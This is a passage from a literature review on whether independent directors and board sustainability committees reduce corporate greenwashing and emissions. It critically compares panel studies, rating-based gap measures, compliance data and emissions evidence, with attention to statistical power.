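The two main studies cover nearly the same years, 2012 to 2016 and 2012 to 2017, so the period cannot explain why they disagree. Differences between countries are a more plausible explanation, because directors may behave differently where a regulator is likely to catch a false claim, as the earlier example with penalties suggests. But Ghitti and colleagues cite research in which regulatory pressure discouraged independent directors from promoting sustainability, while social norms encouraged them.

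In *When Good Governance Isn't Enough*, Iranda and Yuyetta (2026) directly tested the role of outside pressure, using 2017 to 2023 data on 34 non-financial companies listed on the Indonesian stock exchange. Board independence had no direct effect on greenwashing, but it reduced greenwashing more where government pressure was stronger. This fits the idea that directors need a reason to be strict.

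The sample is too small to support firm conclusions, though. Seven years of data on 34 companies give at most 238 observations. Even if these were all independent, the study would struggle to detect a correlation weaker than about 0.13. But they aren't independent, because a company's board changes little from year to year. If the extra years added no information, the limit would be about 0.34. The study might therefore miss an association as strong as the one in Yu and colleagues' data, and would probably miss one as weak as Ghitti and colleagues'. The result for government pressure is also one of several combinations of board features and outside pressures, and testing more combinations makes a chance finding more likely.

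In a master's thesis, *Assessing the Credibility of ESG Reporting in Finnish Listed Companies*, Vainionpää (2026) also found no strong evidence that board independence matters. Vainionpää studied companies on the Helsinki exchange from 2014 to 2023 and asked a slightly different question, whether a company's overall ESG score tracks its environmental score more closely when the board is more independent. The environmental score is part of the overall score, so the two would move together whatever the board did. Vainionpää warns about this overlap, which makes any effect of directors hard to detect.

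The two studies also use different controls. Yu and colleagues control for institutional ownership, which is higher at companies with more independent directors (a correlation of 0.49). Ghitti and colleagues leave it out, but control for the share of women on the board and whether the company follows the Global Reporting Initiative's standards for sustainability reports. They also checked whether the politics of a company's home state or recent changes in its carbon emissions could explain their result, and the coefficient remained positive. Nobody has yet added institutional ownership to Ghitti and colleagues' models, or the share of women to Yu and colleagues' models, so the choice of controls could still account for part of the disagreement.

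Differences between the boards in the two samples may matter more. In the American sample, the average board has 11 members, and 85% of them are independent. The middle half of observations fall between 80% and 92%, or roughly nine to ten independent directors out of 11. Ghitti and colleagues therefore mostly compare boards with one insider to boards with two. In the worldwide sample, the average board is only 58% independent, and a typical difference in independence between companies amounts to nearly three directors.

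Both findings could then be correct. Adding independent directors to a board full of managers might make it a better check, while removing the last insider other than the chief executive might leave the chief executive as the only director who knows the business. This would fit Harris and Raviv's argument that insiders bring information that outsiders lack. Yu and colleagues assume in their models that going from 20% to 30% independent directors has the same effect as going from 80% to 90%. They could test this explanation with their existing data by letting the effect vary with the share of independent directors.

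| Possible reason for the opposite signs | What researchers have checked | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| The same ratings count as performance in one study and as promises in the other | Ghitti and colleagues tried six measures, but five put a Refinitiv rating on the side of promises | Conjecture |
| Some samples contain mostly underreporters | Pisano and colleagues examined disclosure and performance separately as well as the mismatch | Partly tested |
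| Independent directors behave differently in different countries | Yu and colleagues allowed for corruption, political rights and income; Iranda and Yuyetta tested government pressure at 34 companies | Partly tested |
| The studies cover different periods | The two main studies cover almost the same years | Ruled out for those two |
| The models include different controls | Ghitti and colleagues added state politics and emissions; Taglialatela and colleagues compared companies with themselves over time | Partly tested |
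| More independence helps at first and then does harm | Nothing so far | Conjecture |

### Whether independence is the right thing to count

The share of independent directors may also be a poor guide to whether a board can resist its chief executive, because directors who joined under that chief executive, known as co-opted directors, can pass the formal tests of independence too. At large US companies, almost every director except the chief executive passes, so it makes sense to look at who was chief executive when each director joined.

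*The dark side of co-opted boards* (Hasan, Miah and colleagues, 2026) examined 570 US companies from 2013 to 2022, using 5,585 yearly observations. Companies with a higher proportion of co-opted directors greenwashed more. The association was stronger at profitable companies and those with more ESG controversies, and weaker at companies whose governance was otherwise strong. This resembles what Westphal and Zajac found about unfulfilled share buyback plans.

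Co-option could also help explain the positive result in the American data. A chief executive who replaces a retired colleague on the board with a friendly outsider makes the board both more independent on paper and more co-opted. If co-opted directors are lenient about inflated claims, greenwashing would rise along with formal independence. This is also a conjecture, and it depends on how often chief executives fill seats this way.

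Hasan and colleagues used propensity score matching to pair companies that had many co-opted directors with similar companies that had few. They also used entropy balancing, which weights companies so that the two groups have similar average characteristics. Both methods adjust only for differences that researchers can measure. For example, they would not account for a domineering chief executive who both picks pliable directors and insists on a flattering report.

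The share of co-opted directors tends to rise with the chief executive's time in the job. If a board of ten replaces one long-standing director each year, two of the ten are co-opted after two years under a new chief executive, and eight are after eight years. A study of co-opted directors is therefore partly a study of long-serving chief executives, who may greenwash more for their own reasons. They might, for example, have old promises to defend or have grown used to a report that nobody questions.

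To separate the effect of a chief executive's tenure from that of board turnover, researchers could compare companies whose chief executives have served equally long but whose boards have changed at different speeds. They could also look only at directors who pass the formal tests of independence, and check whether greenwashing is more common where most of them joined after the chief executive. If it is, a company could meet every listing rule on independence and still have a board that is unlikely to challenge its claims.

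## Panel studies of sustainability committees

Researchers can observe a sustainability committee more directly than independence, since a company either has one or doesn't. Most panel studies compare the gap at companies with a committee to the gap at otherwise similar companies without one. The majority find a smaller gap at companies with a committee, but the largest American study finds a wider one overall. The studies that measure the environmental gap separately all find that it is smaller at companies with a committee.

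### A tiny difference in 41 countries

*Governing Corporate Social Responsibility Decoupling* (Gull, Hussain and colleagues, 2022) covers listed companies in 41 countries from 2003 to 2017, with 25,629 yearly observations. The United States supplied 42% of these, and companies had a sustainability committee in 26%. Gull and colleagues measured the gap between disclosure and performance by subtracting each company's Asset4 performance rating for the previous year from its Bloomberg disclosure score.

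The gap between the two scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.006 lower at companies with a committee. In such a large sample, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is tiny, at less than a twentieth of the sample's standard deviation of 0.133.

Two larger differences lie behind it and nearly cancel out. Gull and colleagues also ran their model on the sum of the two scores, which was 0.082 higher at companies with a committee. If this is a plain sum, as their list of variables defines it, simple algebra separates the two scores:

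*difference in disclosure = (0.082 − 0.006) ÷ 2 = 0.038*

*difference in performance rating = (0.082 + 0.006) ÷ 2 = 0.044*

On a 100-point scale, companies with a committee score 3.8 points higher on disclosure and 4.4 points higher on ratings. Pisano and colleagues similarly found that, among 728 European companies, those with a committee did better on both. Because the two differences are similar in size, looking only at the gap between disclosure and ratings would suggest that committees make almost no difference.

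The higher ratings may have come before the committees, though. Gull and colleagues pair each year's committee data with the previous year's rating, and a new committee can't have raised a rating given before it existed.

The direction of the result is also open to argument. The average gap in the sample is −0.32, which Gull and colleagues interpret as a sign that companies understate their performance. On that reading, a committee makes the mismatch slightly worse, because it goes with a gap even further below zero. But a gap of zero wouldn't show that disclosure matches performance, because Bloomberg's score reflects how much a company publishes, while Asset4 grades it against other companies. For the same reason, the sample averages of about 31 and 63 out of 100 don't show that the typical company leaves half of its good work unreported. The safer conclusion is that, at companies with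 a committee, ratings are higher by slightly more than disclosure is.

Gull and colleagues tried several ways to deal with the selection problem. When they matched companies that had committees with similar companies that didn't, the difference stayed at 0.006. Two other methods gave much larger differences, 0.083 and 0.091, but these are harder to believe than the matched estimate. The first predicts whether a company has a committee from how common committees are in its industry and country. This works only if whatever makes committees common there has no other effect on the gap, and pressure from investors could easily affect both. The second uses past values of the variables. The Sargan test, a standard check of whether such values are suitable, rejected them, although Gull and colleagues read the result as support.

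The result reverses among mining and forestry companies, where those with a committee had a gap 0.018 wider than those without one. Gull and colleagues suggest that companies in closely watched industries may set up committees for show. This exception is based on only 1,442 observations, but it is awkward because environmental claims matter a great deal in these industries.

### Environmental action, and talk about other things

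Qiu's doctoral thesis, *Green or Blue?* (2023), found that American companies with a sustainability committee had a wider overall gap between "external" actions, which are mainly disclosures and claims, and "internal" ones, such as policies and working practices. The thesis covers 2,759 listed companies from 2002 to 2021, of which 416 had a committee at some point. Qiu used yes-or-no entries in the Refinitiv database to count how many of 21 external and 20 internal actions each company took. The gap is the external count minus the internal count, divided by the logarithm of the company's assets. The models compare each company with itself over time, so the estimates depend on companies that gained or lost a committee.

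| Subject | External actions | Internal actions | Gap | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.069 | +0.009 (unclear) | +0.067 | +0.17 |
| Environmental | +0.012 | +0.023 | −0.010 | −0.07 |
| Social | +0.032 | −0.019 | +0.053 | +0.27 |
| Governance | +0.025 | +0.003 (unclear) | +0.024 | +0.07 |

(The gaps don't exactly match the differences between the columns, because Qiu capped extreme values of each variable separately.)

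For a company of average size, having a sustainability committee is associated with 0.57 more external actions, such as claims or disclosures, but only 0.07 more internal ones, such as policies. On environmental issues, the increase is larger for internal actions (0.19) than for external ones (0.10), but it still amounts to only about one more internal action for every five companies.

The environmental result is borderline statistically significant in the main model. It becomes clearer when Qiu matches companies that have committees with similar companies that never had one. In this comparison, having a committee is associated with an environmental gap that is 0.021 smaller and an overall gap that is 0.023 wider. The overall estimate is about a third of the original.

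Qiu calls the pattern "bluewashing", a term for exaggerated social claims, and attributes it to companies' incentives. Saving energy saves money, and outsiders can check it fairly easily, while a statement about working conditions is easy to make and hard to verify. *Do Sustainability Committees Mitigate or Exacerbate ESG Decoupling?*, a journal article that uses the same sample, concludes that committees promote symbolic practices over substantive ones. That conclusion fits the social results reasonably well, since claims rose and internal actions fell, but it doesn't fit the environmental results. Qiu also mentions a more innocent possibility, that a company with a new committee announces its plans before carrying them out. If so, the gap should close after a few years, but nobody has yet tested this in these data.

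In Qiu's estimates, a committee is associated with a smaller environmental gap only where institutional investors, such as pension funds, hold more than about 64% of the shares. Where they hold less, the gap is wider. This fits the theory that directors need a reason to be strict, which large investors may give them by asking what the committee has achieved.

European companies with a sustainability committee had smaller gaps between their disclosure scores and their ratings on environmental, social and governance matters. Erol and Çankaya (2023), in *The Impacts of Firm-Level and Country-Level Variables*, studied 326 companies in the STOXX Europe 600 share index from 2009 to 2020. They measured the gap by subtracting each company's Refinitiv rating from its Bloomberg disclosure score, both out of 100, and adjusting for the sector average. At companies with a committee, the environmental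 gap was 3.7 points lower, the social gap 3.3, the governance gap 2.0 and the overall gap 1.9.

Erol and Çankaya don't report how widely the gaps vary, so it is hard to judge whether 3.7 points is a lot. They also had to drop 254 of their 580 companies, mostly because of missing data, and the remaining companies probably report more fully. Tying executives' pay to sustainability was associated with an overall gap 2.8 points lower, a bigger difference than for a committee. Pay is one of the few things a board can use to change what managers do, so this result is at least consistent with directors having more effect when they use their powers than when they review reports.

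Rennes School of Business' *Sustainability committee and environmental decoupling* summarises a 2024 paper by Gull and other colleagues that looked only at the environment, using 11,801 yearly observations from 37 countries between 2002 and 2019. Companies with a committee again had less environmental decoupling, meaning disclosure in excess of performance. This result didn't depend on a company's industry or the quality of its governance, although it had depended on both in the 2022 paper.

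| Study | Companies | Difference in the gap where there is a committee |
|---|---|---|
| Gull and colleagues (2022) | 41 countries, 2003–2017 | Overall: 0.6 points lower out of 100 (0.05 standard deviations) |
| Gull and others (2024) | 37 countries, 2002–2019 | Environmental: lower |
| Qiu | United States, 2002–2021 | Overall: 0.17 standard deviations higher; environmental: 0.07 lower |
| Erol and Çankaya | Europe, 2009–2020 | Overall: 1.9 points lower out of 100; environmental: 3.7 lower |

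### Points for having a committee

A rating firm may give a company credit for having a sustainability committee, just as it may for having independent directors. If that credit were two points, the gap would shrink by two points even if the committee did nothing. Erol and Çankaya found an overall difference of about that size.

Erol and Çankaya used Refinitiv's data on whether a company has a committee to explain a gap calculated from Refinitiv's ratings. Neither they nor Gull and colleagues report how many points, if any, the rating gives for having a committee, so readers can't subtract those points from the results. The 4.4-point difference in ratings in the 41-country study has the same weakness.

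The result in Qiu's thesis depends on whether the committee itself counts as an internal action. The thesis adapts an earlier measure by Olga Hawn and Ioannis Ioannou, who counted a CSR committee as one. Qiu removed that item because otherwise every new committee would automatically have narrowed the gap. For a company of average size, one more internal action lowers the gap by 1 ÷ 8.17, or 0.12. With the item included, the gap at companies with a committee would have been about 0.055 narrower instead of 0.067 wider, reversing the thesis's conclusion. Taglialatela and colleagues drew on the same family of data but counted a committee as communication, which pushes the gap the other way. Some of the measures therefore build in an answer to the question these studies are supposed to settle, which is whether a committee is talk or action.

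The points a rating firm gives for having a committee probably don't explain the whole result. Such points would most naturally count toward governance, yet Erol and Çankaya found a larger difference in the environmental gap than in the governance gap. Unless Refinitiv counts the committee as environmental performance, something else must explain the environmental result.

The same breakdown by subject helps explain the conflicting findings on independent directors. In Erol and Çankaya's data, a ten-percentage-point increase in the independent share of the board is associated with a governance gap 1.5 points lower, an environmental gap 0.4 points higher, and an overall gap 0.6 points lower. Yu and colleagues, whose method Erol and Çankaya adapted, reported only an overall gap, so their finding that independent boards greenwash less may have come from governance ratings that reward independence.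 The European estimate for the environmental gap is small but has the same sign as the one Ghitti and colleagues found in the United States.

One way to avoid the problem is to study an outcome that isn't measured partly by whether a company has a committee. Driss, Drobetz and colleagues (2024), in *The Sustainability committee and environmental disclosure*, examined how well companies in 35 countries reported their greenhouse gas emissions between 2010 and 2017. Companies with a committee reported their emissions better. This is evidence that committees are more than symbolic, since investors can use good emissions figures. The result doesn't show whether emissions fell, and a standard gap score could count the better reporting as greenwashing.

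### Which companies form committees

Companies that already have high ESG ratings are more likely to form a committee. In Qiu's data, a company whose ESG score was at the 75th percentile was 3.65 percentage points more likely to have a committee the following year than one at the 25th percentile. This difference is substantial, since companies had a committee in only 12.6% of observations. Larger boards, more independent boards and boards with more women were also more likely to have one.

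*Corporate Social Responsibility Committee* (Chu, Li and Zou, 2025), a worldwide study of why companies create these committees voluntarily, found that the decision is influenced by demands from shareholders and other outsiders, the company's own needs, and the cost of a separate committee. Comparing a company with itself over time, as Qiu does, can't rule out the effect of a change in that outside pressure. If a big investor threatens to sell its shares, a company might appoint a committee and cut its pollution in the same year, and the regression would attribute the cut to the committee.

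### A committee alongside independent directors

A committee might also make independent directors more effective. The full board could ask better questions if a few members had already studied the figures. *Do board characteristics impact greenwashing?* (Ma and Ahmad, 2024) tested this in China by treating the committee as a "moderator", a factor that changes the strength of another relationship. The study covered 587 manufacturing companies on the Shanghai exchange between 2014 and 2023, and again measured greenwashing by subtracting an Asset4 performance score from a Bloomberg disclosure score.

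The coefficient on the independent share of the board was −0.04 at companies without a committee and −0.05 at companies with one. Ma and Ahmad conclude that committees strengthen the work of independent directors and are not merely symbolic. But their averages imply that the independent share is measured from 0 to 1, so ten more percentage points of independence are associated with a gap only 0.004 lower without a committee and 0.005 lower with one. The standard deviation of the gap is 1.29, so neither difference would matter to an investor. The committee's own coefficient is also small, between −0.007 and −0.038 depending on the model.

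Errors in the paper make even these numbers doubtful, and the study adds very little to the case for committees. The text gives the moderating effect on independence as 0.017, while the table of results gives −0.01. The reported average profitability is higher than the reported maximum. The committee variable can only be 0 or 1, which limits its standard deviation to about 0.5, but the paper reports 0.67.

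### Members, remit and meetings

Some committees presumably do more than others, and Gull and colleagues tried to find out which. The average committee in their 2022 paper had 4.6 members, about 90% of them independent, with an average of 3.4 years' service on the committee. The gap was 0.003 lower for each additional member and 0.002 lower for each additional year of average service. In the 2024 paper, however, the gap was higher for committees with more members and for those with longer average service.

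| Feature of the committee | 2022 paper: overall gap | 2024 paper: environmental gap |
|---|---|---|
| More members | Smaller | Larger |
| Longer service | Smaller | Larger |
| More independent members | Smaller | Smaller |
| More women | No clear difference | Smaller |

A larger committee brings more knowledge, but each member may leave the work to the others, as in Harris and Raviv's model. Directors who serve for a long time learn how the company works, but they may also become too friendly with its managers. Gull and colleagues review earlier research with mixed findings on size. One study links larger committees to more engagement with social responsibility, and another links them to worse performance. Designing a committee around any of these findings would be unwise.

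Independence is the only feature with a clear result in the same direction in both papers. Its importance is impossible to judge from the 2022 paper, because the summary statistics mix two scales, with an average of 0.898 and a maximum of 100. If the coefficient of −0.002 is for one percentage point, a ten-point increase in independence goes with a gap 0.02 lower, more than three times the difference for having a committee at all. If it is for the whole range from no independent members to all independent members, the same increase goes with a gap 0.0002 lower.

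Studies also differ in what they count as a sustainability committee. Gull and colleagues searched for committee names containing words such as "sustainability" and "environment", but also "ethics", "safety" and "human resources". They then dropped cases where their result disagreed with Bloomberg's or Asset4's records, which removes some mistakes but doesn't show what a committee spends its time on. Qiu found 206 different committee names among American companies.

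A committee's remit seems to matter. Qiu describes a 2019 study in which Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash sorted American companies' committees by the group each was meant to serve. A committee devoted to one group, such as employees or the local community, was more strongly associated with performance on matters concerning that group. This pattern is better evidence that committees have an effect than a general improvement in ratings would be. If companies formed committees only because they were well run, or if rating firms simply gave points for having one, safety committees should be associated with better environmental scores about as often as environmental committees are. But selection could still produce the pattern, because a company that plans to cut pollution is likely to choose an environmental committee. The study also relied on commercial ratings.

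Researchers have studied committee members' expertise less. Gull and colleagues describe committees as consisting mostly of sustainability experts, and Qiu also treats members as experts, but neither study measured what the members knew. Qiu warns that expertise could make greenwashing worse, since a director who understands environmental reporting also knows how to make a report flattering. The thesis cites research finding that American banks with more financial expertise on their boards took greater risks before the 2008 crisis and did worse afterwards. The comparison is loose, but it is a useful reminder that expertise doesn't determine whose interests a director serves.

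Gull and colleagues left the frequency of committee meetings for future research. In an Australian study that Qiu also describes, Bradbury, Jia and Li came closer to measuring what committees do by grading them on their composition, authority, resources and diligence. They found that companies with better-graded committees were more likely to have an outside firm check their sustainability reports. An outside check costs money and may turn up embarrassing errors, so a company that wanted a committee only for appearances would have some reason to avoid the check.

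### Adding up the evidence

Gull and colleagues cite a 2019 meta-analysis of independent directors by Neville and colleagues, which pooled studies from many countries and supports the view that independent boards reduce corporate misconduct. This finding may not extend to greenwashing, because misconduct includes fraud and other offences, and a company can greenwash without breaking any law.

Gull and colleagues group earlier studies of sustainability committees by result. Of 11 studies of disclosure, six found more or better disclosure at companies with a committee and five found no clear difference. The evidence on performance looks much stronger, as ten of 12 studies found that companies with a committee did better. But a count like this gives a study of 51 companies the same weight as one of 1,742, and it doesn't show how large the differences were. Journals may also be less willing to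 publish studies that find no clear difference.

The measures of performance are a bigger problem. Seven of the ten favourable studies used commercial ratings. The other three used an index of corporate responsibility, the contents of companies' sustainability reports, and participation in the United Nations Global Compact, which a company can join by promising to follow its principles. Pooling these studies would give a more precise average, but that average would still include any points companies receive in the ratings for having a committee.

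The two studies that found no clear difference were the only ones to use enforcement actions or spending. One examined environmental enforcement actions against 150 American companies, and the other, by Rodrigue, Magnan and Cho, examined environmental expenditure in 219 yearly observations. Both samples are small. A study of 150 companies would probably miss a correlation weaker than about 0.16, and most associations in the large panels are weaker than that, so both studies could have missed a modest effect on pollution.

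## Studies that use pollution, fines and spending instead of ratings

Pollution, fines and spending on cleaner equipment are a harder test of a board than ratings, because a company can't improve them just by adopting a policy or appointing a committee. They show whether a board or committee changes what the company does, but not whether it corrects the company's claims.

### What ratings leave out

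*How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* is one of the first studies to check ratings against companies' environmental records. It examined the most widely used ratings of the time, from the American firm KLD. KLD listed each company's environmental "strengths", such as recycling, management systems and communications, and its "concerns", such as hazardous waste, heavy emissions and trouble with regulators. The concerns summarised a company's past record fairly well, and companies with more of them had slightly more pollution and more violations in later years. The strengths did not accurately predict pollution.

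Researchers who subtract concerns from strengths can get a misleading score. Suppose one company has three strengths and one concern, for a net score of 2, and another has neither, for a score of 0. The first looks better, but only concerns predict anything, and its one concern suggests it will pollute slightly more. Rating firms also disagree with one another, enough that Ghitti and colleagues used their disagreement as a measure of greenwashing.

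The review *Symbolic or Substantive Action* (2026) proposes judging climate action by its intent, the effort behind it (how deeply a company changes its operations) and its results (improvements in environmental performance). Spending is evidence of effort, while emissions and violations are results. A rating can mix all of these with the company's policies and reports.

The weakness of ratings affects one of the best-known studies of boards and the environment. Walls, Berrone and Phan (2012) studied owners, managers and boards together to bring order to research that had produced "fragmented and contradictory results". Their sample was 313 large American companies from 1997 to 2005, most of them in industries with a heavy environmental impact, such as chemicals and electric power. Companies with a powerful chief executive who also chaired the board had more environmental strengths, according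 to *How corporate governance influences environmental performance*, a summary on the news site Trellis.

That result and the similar finding by Taglialatela and colleagues conflict with the monitoring theory. But Walls and colleagues used the same two categories as KLD, and the strengths are the category that did not predict pollution. A powerful chief executive may be good at launching environmental programmes without being good at cutting emissions. Walls and colleagues also had a result more favourable to outside directors, which was that long-term investment was associated with better environmental performance only where the board included outsiders. They took this as a sign that investors will wait for environmental benefits if somebody independent is watching.

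### Fines, prevention and spending at polluting companies

In *The Role of Board Environmental Committees in Corporate Environmental Performance* (2017), Dixon-Fowler and colleagues argued that companies with an environmental committee should perform better environmentally, and that the choice of members should matter, including whether they represent outside groups with a stake in the company. In 2009, for example, the aluminium producer Alcoa and the chemical company DuPont already had former World Wildlife Fund executives on their boards.

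Rodrigue, Magnan and Cho, whose 2013 study the earlier count of committee research included, tested whether such arrangements are substantive or symbolic. They chose American companies in environmentally sensitive industries and used data from 2003 to 2008, starting after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 had forced changes in corporate governance. They reasoned that substantive governance ought to show up in three places:

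- **Compliance:** violations and fines under eight federal laws, including the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act.
- **Pollution prevention:** whether the company takes steps to avoid creating pollution in the first place.
- **Environmental capital spending:** money for long-lived equipment. The average was $150.1 million, or about 0.49% of average assets.

The compliance measure leaves out the main law on hazardous waste. Under that law, a company may have to clean up a site it contaminated decades ago, when the rules were looser, so the obligation is weak evidence about its present managers or directors.

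Environmental governance was mostly unrelated to the three outcomes, except that companies offering environmental incentives did somewhat better on pollution prevention.

Rodrigue and colleagues adjusted for a company's past environmental spending when explaining its violations, which could have hidden an effect of committees on compliance. If a committee prevents violations by persuading the board to buy better equipment, adjusting for spending removes that effect. But in that case committees should have been associated with higher spending, and they weren't.

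The exception for incentives is also weaker than it looks. This one positive result concerns pollution prevention, which Rodrigue and colleagues appear to have measured using KLD's list of strengths. If so, it is the only one of the three outcomes that came from a rating firm.

Eccles, Ioannou and colleagues (2012), in *Pay for Environmental Performance*, studied rewards that companies offer employees for reducing carbon emissions. Comparing companies with themselves over time and with similar companies, they found that emissions were higher where the rewards were monetary and lower where they were non-monetary. They suggest that payment may displace people's wish to do good for its own sake. Another possible explanation is that companies with rising emissions are more likely to turn to bonuses.

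Rodrigue and colleagues then interviewed corporate directors to find out why governance made so little difference. The directors described environmental governance as a way to protect the company's reputation and avoid trouble with regulators, and didn't necessarily intend it to improve environmental performance beyond that. Their accounts deserve some weight, because directors trying to impress an interviewer would presumably have claimed more.

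A defensive board could still do some good, since directors who fear regulators have a reason to prevent violations. The compliance data should have shown this effect but didn't, perhaps because management already worked hard to avoid fines or because the sample was too small. A defensive board has much less reason to cut pollution that is legal and draws no complaints, and most greenhouse gas emissions have been of that kind.

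Some of the evidence on compliance is positive. *CSR Governance Committee and Carbon Emission Performance* (Meqbel, Alta'any and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2002 study by Kassinis and Vafeas, which found that companies with more independent directors faced fewer environmental lawsuits. Lawsuits, like fines, also depend on whether somebody looks for an offence and decides to pursue it, so a company can have a clean record because it operates cleanly or because inspectors seldom visit.

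### Carbon plans and carbon emissions

Comparing a company's plans with its emissions is the most direct way to test whether its board changes more than appearances. Haque and Ntim (2018) did this in *Environmental Policy, Sustainable Development, Governance Mechanisms and Environmental Performance* for 256 non-financial companies on the London stock exchange, using 2,245 yearly observations from 2002 to 2014. They counted each company's carbon reduction initiatives, from 0 to 8 with an average of only 2, and separately recorded its greenhouse gas emissions.

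Companies with more independent directors had more initiatives. The link grew stronger after the Climate Change Act of 2008, which set legally binding limits on the United Kingdom's total emissions. But board independence had no clear relation to companies' emissions, either alone or in combination with the Act. Executive pay and following the Global Reporting Initiative's standards also had no clear relation to emissions.

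Haque and Ntim interpret this as symbolic compliance. They suggest that an independent board may try to satisfy outsiders who care about the climate while protecting shareholders who care about returns. They also point out that independent directors may lack the power to make executives commit money for the long term.

Only capital investment and board size had a clear relation to emissions. Companies that invested more in capital projects emitted less, and companies with larger boards emitted more. The board size result would fit Harris and Raviv's argument that each director makes less effort as the board grows. It may also reflect company size, because large companies often have large boards and the adjustment for size may be imperfect.

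Morrison, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *International Cooperation and Corporate Strategies*, found the same division for committees in 13 emerging economies between 2002 and 2022. Companies with a board sustainability committee took more initiatives to move to cleaner energy, but the committee had no significant effect on their carbon emissions. The same was true of pay linked to sustainability. Companies with more of these initiatives also had weaker financial performance, so the initiatives may have cost money and been more than publicity. Such spending need not reduce total emissions, because a company can build a solar array and still burn more coal as it grows.

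These two studies found a clear effect of boards on plans and an unclear effect on pollution, but the results may differ only because pollution is harder to measure. To show that the effects differ, researchers would have to put both outcomes on a common scale and test the difference between the two effects.

*Does the Establishment of Sustainability Committees Reduce Carbon Emissions?* also found no significant reduction from setting up a committee, using 983 observations of Taiwanese companies from 2015 to 2020. Companies emitted more if their committees had more women or a higher proportion of experts, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The link with experts probably arises because heavy emitters face the most pressure and recruit experts in response. The same selection problem can therefore make committees look worse than they are, as well as better.

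### Studies that find lower emissions

Meqbel and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about committees. Among non-financial companies in a worldwide Bloomberg share index from 2010 to 2020, those with a CSR committee had better carbon emission performance. So did companies whose committees were larger, met more often or had an independent chair. The results held when the researchers used two statistical methods meant to address selection bias and other measures of carbon performance.

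The finding on meetings is especially useful because Gull and colleagues left that question open. A company that wants a committee for appearances has little reason to have it meet often. But management may also have brought the committee a large programme of work, which would explain both the more frequent meetings and the lower emissions.

Cezanne, Del Lo and colleagues likewise concluded that a sustainability committee can help limit emissions. They examined 305 listed companies in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and Japan from 2015 to 2021, using emission intensity, which is emissions relative to company size. Intensity is a fair way to compare small and large companies, but it can fall while total emissions rise. If a company's sales grow by 20% and its emissions by 8%, its emissions per unit of sales fall by 10%. A committee might deserve credit for that improvement, even though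 the company emits more in total.

Some studies also link independent directors to better environmental performance. *Towards sustainable management* found lower pollution at companies with more independent boards. *Synergies between corporate social responsibility precedence and sustainable development goals* studied 1,072 companies and found that those with more independent directors, and with better attendance at board meetings, used less energy and water and produced less waste.

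In the second of these studies, companies with a CSR committee were more likely to report their energy use, water use and waste. Researchers can study only the figures that exist, so a committee can change which companies enter the sample. If two companies are equally wasteful but only one has a committee that insists on publishing the figures, only that company will appear in the data as a heavy user of water. To correct for this, the researchers estimated which companies would report and adjusted the main results accordingly. The correction works only if they understood why some companies don't report.

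### Where the emissions figures come from

Even emissions data described as "measured" depend partly on the companies themselves. Regulators issue fines, but companies usually calculate their own greenhouse gas emissions from fuel bills and production records. If a company publishes no figures, a data provider may estimate them. *Tracking business opportunities for climate solutions using AI in regulated accounting reports* uses emissions figures from the provider TruCost and explains that these combine companies' disclosures with estimates based on their industry activities.

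Estimates of this kind make a board's effect on emissions harder to detect. Suppose the provider multiplies a cement company's output by the industry's average emissions per tonne. If the directors approve a new kiln that cuts emissions by 15%, the estimate stays the same as long as output does. A study with many estimated figures could therefore find no effect even where boards had reduced emissions.

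Better reporting can also make a good committee look bad. If a committee discovered that the company had left a foreign subsidiary out of its total, reported emissions would rise that year even if actual emissions did not. Conversely, a company that wants to look clean can choose assumptions that lower its reported emissions. Driss and colleagues found that companies with a committee report emissions better, so data quality probably differs between the groups that researchers want to compare.

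### From disclosure to emissions

Arranging the results by outcome shows whether they weaken as the measure gets closer to physical pollution.

| Outcome | More independent directors | A sustainability committee |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Pisano and colleagues: no strong effect | Gull and colleagues' count: more or better in six of 11 studies |
| Performance, mostly from ratings | Caccialanza: higher ratings | Gull and colleagues' count: better in ten of 12 studies |
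| Carbon and energy initiatives | Haque and Ntim: more | Morrison and colleagues: more |
| Violations, fines and lawsuits | Kassinis and Vafeas: fewer lawsuits | Rodrigue and colleagues: no clear difference |
| Environmental capital spending | Not tested in these studies | Rodrigue and colleagues: no clear difference |
| Greenhouse gas emissions | Haque and Ntim: no clear difference | Morrison and colleagues and the Taiwanese study: no clear difference; Meqbel and colleagues and Cezanne and colleagues: better |

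*Steering Sustainability* (Caccialanza, 2026) covers 2,202 companies in 11 large economies from 2010 to 2021. Those with a higher proportion of independent directors had higher environmental, social and governance scores.

The results weaken from disclosure to emissions, but not steadily. They are most consistent for ratings, which may give a company points for having the arrangements under study. They are still positive for initiatives, but mixed for violations and emissions. The committee results for compliance and spending come from a single study, so those two rows are weak evidence.

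Counting the favourable and unfavourable studies in the emissions row would be a poor way to settle the question, because they cover different countries and some use total emissions while others use emissions intensity. At most, these studies suggest that companies with a sustainability committee don't reliably have lower emissions.

### Slow change and weak tests

Defenders of boards can reply that emissions change slowly. A power station may run for decades, and if a committee persuades the board to replace one this year, emissions won't fall until the new plant opens. In the Taiwanese results, companies that spent more on research and development emitted more at first but achieved larger reductions over time, which may be a sign of such delays.

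Many models are also designed to detect quick effects. Haque and Ntim, for example, take account of each company's emissions in the previous year, which leaves the board to explain only what has changed since then. A small yearly effect can still add up. With invented numbers, suppose emissions, measured in logarithms, follow this rule:

*this year's emissions = 0.9 × last year's emissions + other factors − 0.01 if there is a committee*

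The committee cuts emissions by about 1% in its first year. The cut grows to about 4% after five years and eventually approaches 0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or roughly 10%. If the estimate of the first-year effect has a standard error of one percentage point, a researcher could not distinguish it from zero and would report it as statistically insignificant, despite the much larger long-run cut.

Emissions also vary so much between companies that even a large effect is hard to see. In Haque and Ntim's sample, emissions have a standard deviation of 2.43, presumably in natural logarithms, which means that a company one standard deviation above another emits about 11 times as much. If half of the companies had a committee, the standard error of a simple comparison between the two halves would be:

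*2 × 2.43 ÷ √2,245 = 0.10*

A 10% cut in emissions is a difference of 0.105 on this scale, about the same as the standard error, so the comparison would probably miss it. If company size and industry explained 90% of the variation, adjusting for them would reduce the standard error to 0.03 and make the cut easy to detect. But the 2,245 observations come from only 256 companies, and if the extra years of data from each company added no information, the standard error would return to 0.10.

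When data are noisy, a finding of no significant effect can be consistent with a committee that does nothing or with one that cuts emissions by a tenth, a worthwhile reduction. Noise also makes favourable findings less reliable. When a test is weak, only unusually large estimates reach statistical significance, and these tend to exaggerate the true effect.

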